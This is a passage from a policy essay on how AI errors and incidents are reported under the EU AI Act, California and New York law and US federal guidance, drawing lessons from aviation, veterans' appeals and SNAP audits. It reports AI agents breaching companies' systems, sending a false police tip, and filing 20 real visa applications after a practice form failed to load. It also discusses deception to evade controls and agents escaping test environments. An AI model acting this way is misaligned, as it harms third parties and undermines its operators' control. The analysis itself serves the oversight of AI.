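| Declared accuracy (Article 15) | State the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in its instructions | December 2027 or August 2028 |
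| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | Collect and analyse data on performance after the system goes on sale | August 2026 |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Notify the authorities | August 2026 |

The dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. The December 2027 date applies to systems that are classed as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and the August 2028 date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

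The declared accuracy has two limitations. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, measures it and has considerable freedom under the Act to decide which metrics are relevant. The figure also describes only the system, not the people who use it. A hospital could buy a mole-checker with an accurately declared recall of 0.90 and still not know how many of its correct warnings the dermatologists will reject.

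The logs could help trace errors, but the six-month minimum for keeping them would be too short for the melanoma that a second doctor found after 11 months. The Act also doesn't require a record of what the dermatologist thought before she saw the advice.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 73 applies to incidents and malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to one of four outcomes:

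- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. *Article 73* also sets deadlines, which run from when the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

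It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes without first telling the authorities. This rule is valuable because a company that quickly replaces a faulty model may also remove the best evidence of what went wrong. The authorities have seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

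It is unclear whether the duty to report under Article 73 binds anyone yet. The July 2026 amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 73. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, explains that provisions the amendment didn't postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026. The duty to report is therefore formally in force, but it falls only on providers of high-risk systems, and the classification rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A regulator would probably struggle to penalise a company for failing to report before then.

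Many older systems may stay exempt even after that date. The Act will generally apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring model in November 2027 and use it for years without its provider having to report a serious incident. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

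Official guidance has also been slow. The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025 on reporting serious incidents. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft almost eight weeks after that deadline. The amendment gives the Commission until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, more than a year after the monitoring duty formally began to apply.

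### California and New York

The two American state laws cover a much smaller group of companies, the developers of "frontier" models, which are the most powerful general-purpose ones. California's SB 53 requires them to report a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or injury
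- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it.

An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

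New York's RAISE Act originally used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition but, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. A shorter deadline gives the authorities more time to limit the damage, but a developer may know little about the cause after three days.

The deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt, but the definition's other three cases require actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's definition of a serious incident also excludes near misses.

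Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the RAISE Act covers the wrong set of systems. The Act identifies frontier models by the money and computing power spent on training them. But an AI agent that can move money or control a computer can do more damage than a frontier model that only answers questions, even if the agent is built on a cheaper model. Matias and Zhang would define risk by a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it.

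They also point out that anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so its developer may never learn that something went wrong. They want reporting to cover every company in the supply chain. This seems right for AI-assisted decisions in general. A hospital will usually notice a harmful recommendation before the underlying model's developer does, and it knows how its staff responded.

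### Errors that fall below every threshold

The table shows how these laws would probably treat some errors in AI-assisted decisions, assuming that Article 73 fully applied.

| Error | Reportable under Article 73? | Reportable in California or New York? |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's model rejects 300 applicants who would have repaid | No, unless it discriminates unlawfully | No |
| A welfare model misreads incomes and delays 10,000 payments by a month | Probably not | No |
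| A loan officer wrongly overrides a correct recommendation | No | No |
| A mole-checker misses a melanoma, but the dermatologist removes it anyway | No | No |
| A mole-checker misses a melanoma and the patient dies | No, but rules on medical devices apply | No |
| A hiring tool illegally favours men | Yes | No |

The death isn't reportable under Article 73 because, for medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Device law has its own reporting system for deaths and injuries. This avoids duplicate reports, but medical device forms will remain the main source of information about AI errors, even though they often leave out basic facts about those errors.

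The main weakness of thresholds is that they depend on how badly an event harms someone, so they can miss harm that is small for each person but large in total. In the welfare case, if each late payment costs a family €50 in overdraft fees, the model has cost 10,000 families €500,000 without seriously harming any of them. Regularly publishing error rates would reveal this, but the DSA's duty to report accuracy covers only online content moderation.

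The loan officer's mistake is also missing, but because Article 73 applies only when there is an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and here the system worked properly. If the officer had accepted a wrong recommendation, the law could cover the result, because it includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. Even if every required report were filed, the reports would include some cases of over-reliance but hardly any of under-reliance. A regulator who looked only at these reports might conclude that staff should overrule AI more often, when in some offices they should overrule it less often.

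### How the 2026 agent incidents came to light

During 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into other companies' systems or took unrequested actions on real websites. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September by an AI governance think tank, says the public found out through independent research, announcements by AI companies, companies that the agents had breached, and government evaluators. The brief doesn't list mandatory reports among these sources, although several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting rules.

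One of the affected companies was Hugging Face, an AI model host that OpenAI's agents breached. California officials said the incident didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Most of the law's categories require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. OpenAI did notify the EU, where developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

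Matias and Zhang write that other developers then quickly identified similar incidents of their own, which they hadn't previously discovered or disclosed. A duty to report known incidents would not have covered the ones that nobody had discovered.

A smaller case shows how long detection can take. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about the incident in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it.

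Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. If the law had given it 15 days from when it learned of the tip, it could have easily met the deadline. Such deadlines can reward companies for not looking for incidents, because the deadline never applies to an incident they don't discover. Requiring developers to check what their agents did within, say, a week of each test would have shortened the delay far more than a tighter reporting deadline.

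In another case, Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported this to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

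Better automated monitoring would help but probably isn't enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Outsiders such as the Philadelphia police therefore need an easy way to tell a developer that something looks wrong.

### US federal steps in autumn 2026

The federal government responded to these incidents within days but did not create a legal duty to report. After Anthropic's October disclosures, the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*,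 quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It is unclear what it could do to a company that did not report an incident.

The day after that meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security measures. A near miss is an event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or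 imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

These definitions are much broader than California's in that nobody has to be hurt or even affected. The visa applications would probably qualify, and so would an agent that escapes its test environment and does nothing further. But the definitions leave out actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking. Ordinary wrong answers aren't control incidents either, even when the error is serious, as when an agent follows its instructions and recommends the wrong cancer treatment.

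NIST, NSA and CISA also advise developers to drill their staff, set up channels for outsiders to report incidents, and agree in advance how to score severity. Hoefer adds that the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, an analysis of root causes and stronger controls before an agent resumes work. This advice is sensible, and a developer that followed it would learn far more from an incident than the law currently requires. But it is voluntary, and the developers most likely to follow it are probably those that already investigate their incidents.

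Much of the detail is still missing. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists future work that includes sharing information about incidents and dividing responsibility between developers, the organisations that deploy their models, and users.

### Should companies have to report more?

GovAI argues that current rules don't reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that anyone independent investigates them, or that other developers learn from them. Its brief makes seven recommendations:

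1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish which agent was responsible for an action.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
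7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they have done so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The case for independent investigation is strong. The investigations that followed the Hugging Face breach were voluntary and limited in scope, and GovAI says they produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. A company that investigates itself decides which questions to ask, and it has little reason to ask whether it should have delayed a profitable product. The EU's rules don't solve this problem, because they don't require outside investigations or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

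There is also good reason to require reports of near misses, at least for rare and dangerous failures. If an agent escapes its test environment ten times for every time it harms someone, a regulator who hears only about the harm misses most of the evidence. Researchers already use definitions that cover near misses. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, for example, counts events that "did or could have caused harm".

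One of the three main arguments for keeping the duties narrower is the burden on companies. Sidhu and colleagues point out that automated monitors already produce many alerts, which people have to sort through to find the real incidents. A broad definition of a near miss would add to this work, and small companies would find the extra work harder to handle than large ones.

Another problem is confidentiality. A useful report may contain patients' data, trade secrets or an unfixed security flaw. Hoefer notes that it may also state what engineers knew and when, which would help anyone suing or prosecuting the company. A company that expects this may write as little as the law allows. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force has urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. Such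 protection would probably encourage candour, but if it had no conditions, a company could report a dangerous fault and not fix it.

The third argument is that authorities could receive more reports than they can use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief from an industry body, stresses that actionable information should reach the right people in time. The concern is reasonable, even though the industry has an obvious interest in fewer duties. If 30 clinics each check 10,000 moles a year with a model that is wrong about one mole in ten, the model will make 30,000 errors a year. If every error were reported, an official who spent an hour on each report would need about 19 years to read one year's reports.

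This is a good argument against reporting every error individually, but a weak one against measuring errors. The clinics could audit 400 randomly chosen decisions a year to estimate the model's error rate to within about 3 percentage points, and use the same cases to estimate the dermatologists' error rate. They would then need to report individually only the rare cases that caused serious harm or revealed a fault that other clinics might share.

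## Does reporting errors prevent later harm?

A report prevents harm only if it leads to a change. Sidhu and colleagues note that collecting information about AI incidents does not in itself reduce risk. For example, if a dermatologist tells a manufacturer that its mole-checker missed a melanoma in a blurred photograph, the next patient won't benefit unless someone acts on the report.

| Step | If it works | How it can fail |
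|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the report | An engineer sees it within days | It waits behind 5,000 others |
| Someone finds the cause | The engineer traces the miss to the blur | The clinic didn't keep the photograph |
| Someone with authority makes a change | The manufacturer retrains the model, or clinics insist on sharp photographs | The engineer can't order either change |
| Someone checks the change | Tests show that the new version catches such cases | Nobody notices that it now misses small melanomas |

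If each of four steps succeeds 70% of the time, only about 24% of reports (0.7⁴) lead to a working fix. Reporting a fault in a model may still be worthwhile, because one fix can protect patients at every clinic that uses the model.

### Aviation

Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025), in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, propose a global database of AI incidents in finance and point to aviation as a model. They say the confidential US reporting system contributed to a 95% fall in commercial aviation deaths over two decades.

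Error reporting probably contributed to the decline, but nobody can tell how much from the decline alone. Over the same decades, airlines also adopted better terrain and collision warnings, more reliable engines and better pilot training. The reporting system had been running for more than 20 years when the period began, so its launch doesn't explain the timing of the decline, although reporting continued to grow.

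Accidents also affect reporting. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) cites a study of US commercial aviation in which accidents helped predict later voluntary reports. This can make reporting look more effective than it is. Suppose a country averages four accidents a year but has eight in one bad year. Alarmed pilots file more reports the following year, and accidents fall back to about four. The drop would look like a result of the reports, but it probably would have happened even if nobody had read them.

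Individual cases are better evidence that reporting can prevent harm. In 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. A shared report might well have saved the flight, and the US set up its confidential reporting system soon afterwards. Crashes that were prevented don't appear in accident records, so it is much harder to say how many the system has prevented since.

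Even in aviation, lessons from accidents often aren't shared. Kolomiiets cites a finding that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 led to a published final report.

### A randomised test at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears cases from US veterans who dispute decisions about disability payments and other benefits. Veterans who lose there can appeal to a federal court, which often sends the case back to the Board. The Board ran a review programme to measure its accuracy and reduce the number of cases sent back. The programme tested whether finding errors and telling the decision-maker about them improves decisions, though it didn't involve AI.

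The Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of lawyers. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) compared reviewed decisions with the rest, using data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Because selection was random, the two groups should have differed only in whether the lawyers had reviewed them. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent cases back. The estimates were precise, so a small sample doesn't explain the result.

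One likely reason is that the lawyers counted very little as an error. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), the Board reported an accuracy of 91% to 95% for over a decade. But when the lawyers found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court sent the case back nearly three quarters of the time.

A rough calculation shows how much this limited the programme. Suppose the lawyers review 1,000 drafts and find errors in 60, for an accuracy of 94%, and veterans appeal one decision in ten. About 94 of the appeals concern drafts that the lawyers passed, and the court sends back about 70 of them. Only 6 appeals concern drafts in which the lawyers found an error. Even if the judges fix all of those errors, the number of cases sent back falls by at most 6, from 76 to 70.

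Every error the lawyers recorded lowered the accuracy figure that the Board gave Congress, which probably explains their leniency. The programme's two goals, correcting errors and reporting high accuracy, therefore conflicted. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with the appearance of accuracy. Their view carries some weight because David Ames used to run the review office.

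The later steps failed too. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a statement from Congress's audit office, found that judges could ignore the lawyers' memos and that the Board didn't check whether judges had corrected the errors. The Board also hadn't fully analysed what caused the most common errors. Rulings on issues outside its authority fell from about 20% of recorded errors in 2021 to 4% in 2022, but officials didn't know why, so they couldn't repeat whatever had worked.

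The randomised comparison could have missed a benefit shared by reviewed and unreviewed decisions. If the lawyers' findings led to training that made every judge more careful, both groups would have improved together, and the difference between them would still be zero. But a large improvement of this kind seems unlikely, because GAO found that from 2019 to 2022 the court sent back, at least in part, more than 80% of the cases that veterans appealed.

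### Looking for patterns instead of single errors

By the early 2000s, the US Social Security Administration, which decides disability claims, had learned that returning flawed decisions to judges one at a time did little to change how they decided later cases. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) reports that staff then sorted the reasons for returning cases into 156 types of error and gave each a code. The codes let them see whether an error was concentrated in one office or occurred everywhere.

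If one judge keeps misapplying a rule, that judge may need training, but if judges across the country misapply it, the rule itself may be unclear. The agency found several unclear policies by looking for such widespread errors, and it rewrote its guidance. According to the 2021 report, this made decisions more accurate and consistent. The agency also introduced software called Insight, which checks draft decisions for more than 30 possible problems, such as a citation to a regulation that doesn't exist. Errors fell after judges began to use Insight, but nobody evaluated it rigorously. Gerald Ray, who co-wrote the report, was also a senior official in the agency's appeals office. The evidence that this approach works is therefore weaker than the evidence that the veterans' programme didn't work.

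Radiology departments have tried two ways of learning from errors. In scored peer review, a radiologist reading a new scan also checks a colleague's report on an earlier scan and scores how much she agrees with it. In peer learning, radiologists submit instructive cases, including misses and impressive catches, and the department discusses them without scores or blame.

Scored review can in theory measure an error rate, but radiologists may hesitate to give a colleague a low score, especially if that colleague will soon be scoring them. Suppose 2% of reports contain an important error and reviewers mark down only a quarter of these. A thousand reviews then yield five cases to learn from and a measured error rate of 0.5%. Peer learning should produce more useful cases for the same effort because people choose cases for what they teach, but this selection also means it can't measure how common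 errors are. A department that wants both should use peer learning for teaching and a separate random audit for the error rate.

There is little direct evidence that either approach reduces missed diagnoses. The nearest experimental evidence in the 2021 report by Ho and colleagues comes from health inspectors, whose inspections became more accurate and more consistent when they visited premises together and reviewed each other's work. This method would have the same two drawbacks in a radiology department. It takes two people to do one person's job, and Ho and colleagues warn that peers can settle on the same wrong reading of a rule and approve each other's mistakes.

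### What happens when error rates carry penalties

Penalties for high error rates give an organisation a reason to leave errors uncounted as well as to prevent them. One example is the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food. States decide who qualifies and how much they receive. According to the US Department of Agriculture's *SNAP Quality Control*, states review about 50,000 cases a year and the department rechecks about half. The results determine each state's payment error rate, which covers overpayments and underpayments. For years, states with high rates risked penalties, and those with the lowest or most improved rates won bonuses.

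In 2015 the department's inspector general, USDA OIG, reported that all eight states it reviewed had used private consultants or review committees to shrink errors that the states' own reviewers had found. In one case, a reviewer found that a household had received $164 too much. A consultant suggested averaging the household's child support over a longer period and asking about childcare costs that it hadn't reported, and the recorded error fell to $84. Another state sent 53 cases with errors to its committee, which reduced or removed the errors in 16 of them. This lowered the state's error rate from 3.45% to 2.91% without making its caseworkers any more accurate.

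The states gave extra scrutiny only to cases where reviewers had found an error. This biases the result in one direction, as does rechecking only the cases where a model disagrees with the answer key.

In seven of the states, the reported error rate fell by an average of 55% between the year before they hired a consultant and the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38% to 1.11%. The agency that runs SNAP objected that the auditors hadn't documented other possible causes. The auditors replied that they had found no evidence that better training or computer systems explained such sudden drops. Adjusting for the national trend only reduces the average fall to 52%.

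The national SNAP payment error rate reached a record low of 3.2% in 2013. USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates* says reviews then found data problems in 42 of 53 state agencies, and the department couldn't calculate a national rate for 2015. The US Department of Justice later reached at least six settlements over alleged manipulation of the figures, five of them with state agencies.

The temptation may now be greater because of a new federal law. Digital Government Hub's *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026) calculates that, at existing error rates, 43 states will face penalties under the law, and about two thirds of states would lose more than $100 million a year. States can also lower the rate in ways that hurt the people the programme is meant to help. APHSA's *10 Things to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026), a guide from an association of state welfare agencies, notes that the rate doesn't cover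 refused applications or delays. A state could therefore lower its rate by demanding more paperwork, even if some eligible families gave up.

A regulator that fined hospitals for the errors of their AI decision systems would create the same incentives. Hospitals could recheck only the apparent errors, or stop using the system for difficult patients. The best protection is probably to have someone other than the hospitals count the errors. USDA OIG recommended considering having the federal government or an independent contractor take over the reviews from the states, much as an expert panel had proposed in 1987.

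### AI faults that people found and fixed

Some reports about AI have led to corrections. OpenAI withdrew a faulty ChatGPT update after users complained, and Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw after researchers reported it. In both cases, the company that received the reports could change the product for everyone at once. A faulty hospital tool may be harder to fix, because the vendor controls the model while the hospital controls how its staff use it.

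Recalls are another sign that people find faults and act on them. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which 43 of 903 AI devices authorised in the US (4.8%) had been recalled. But this figure doesn't separate recalls that began with a hospital's report from those that began with the manufacturer's own tests, or show whether patients were safer afterwards.

Routine measurement can find faults that nobody would report. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a prediction model used across the US veterans' health service that raised more false alarms over time. A doctor who sees a few extra false alarms a month is unlikely to recognise a trend. They also cite a study that found that the performance of a kidney injury prediction model drifted in different ways, and that updating the model could improve it.

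Penda Health's clinics in Kenya came closer to completing all four steps. Managers saw that clinicians were leaving many of the AI's red warnings unresolved, coached them, and then measured again and confirmed that fewer were left unresolved. But the later trial found no clear change in patients' outcomes.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin conclude that evidence that governance processes reduce patient harm "remains limited". They cite a 2026 review that identified 77 frameworks for governing AI in healthcare organisations, found that many had limited real-world applicability, and called for studies of their impact. The evidence is limited mostly because there are few studies, so it is a weak reason to think that reporting doesn't work. Sebin and Karaman Sebin argue that organisations should adopt safeguards now but still test whether they work.

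A hospital group could test a reporting system by introducing it first at randomly chosen hospitals and auditing random samples of decisions at all its hospitals. The group would have to compare the audited error rates rather than the number of reports, which should rise wherever the system works. If it also recorded what each report led to, it could see which of the four steps was failing.

### Redress and accountability

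Reporting an error can be worthwhile even if it doesn't prevent the next one, partly because it can help put things right for the person affected. When a state finds that it has underpaid a household, USDA requires it to make up the difference. Agarwal and colleagues count a successful appeal against a platform's removal of a post as evidence of an error, but the appeal also restores the post.

Redressing harm requires a different kind of report than learning from errors does. NASA's analysts remove names from pilots' reports, which encourages pilots to be frank but would make it impossible to find and compensate anyone a pilot had harmed. A hospital that collects anonymous reports about its AI therefore needs a separate way to tell affected patients. Redress can also come too late. Stanford News reported that veterans waited an average of seven years for a decision on a disputed claim, and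 payment cannot undo an 11-month delay in treating a melanoma.

The other reason to report errors is accountability. People whose loans, benefits or diagnoses depend on an AI decision system have a reasonable claim to know how often it is wrong, even if publishing the figure changes nothing. But the figure has to be reported honestly. The Board of Veterans' Appeals and the SNAP agencies published error figures for years, and those figures gave Congress less reason to scrutinize them. Researchers exposed the Board's problems only because they obtained its internal records. The 2021 report by Ho and colleagues recommends that agencies publish data on individual reviewed cases, with identifying details removed, so that outsiders can check the totals.

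Redress is a good reason to tell people about errors that affected them, and accountability is a good reason to publish independently audited error rates, but neither justifies every kind of reporting. If a hospital asks its nurses to file thousands of reports that nobody reads, it provides neither redress nor accountability and leaves the nurses less time for patients. Ames told Stanford News that the Board had wasted some of its most talented lawyers on "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been reducing errors.
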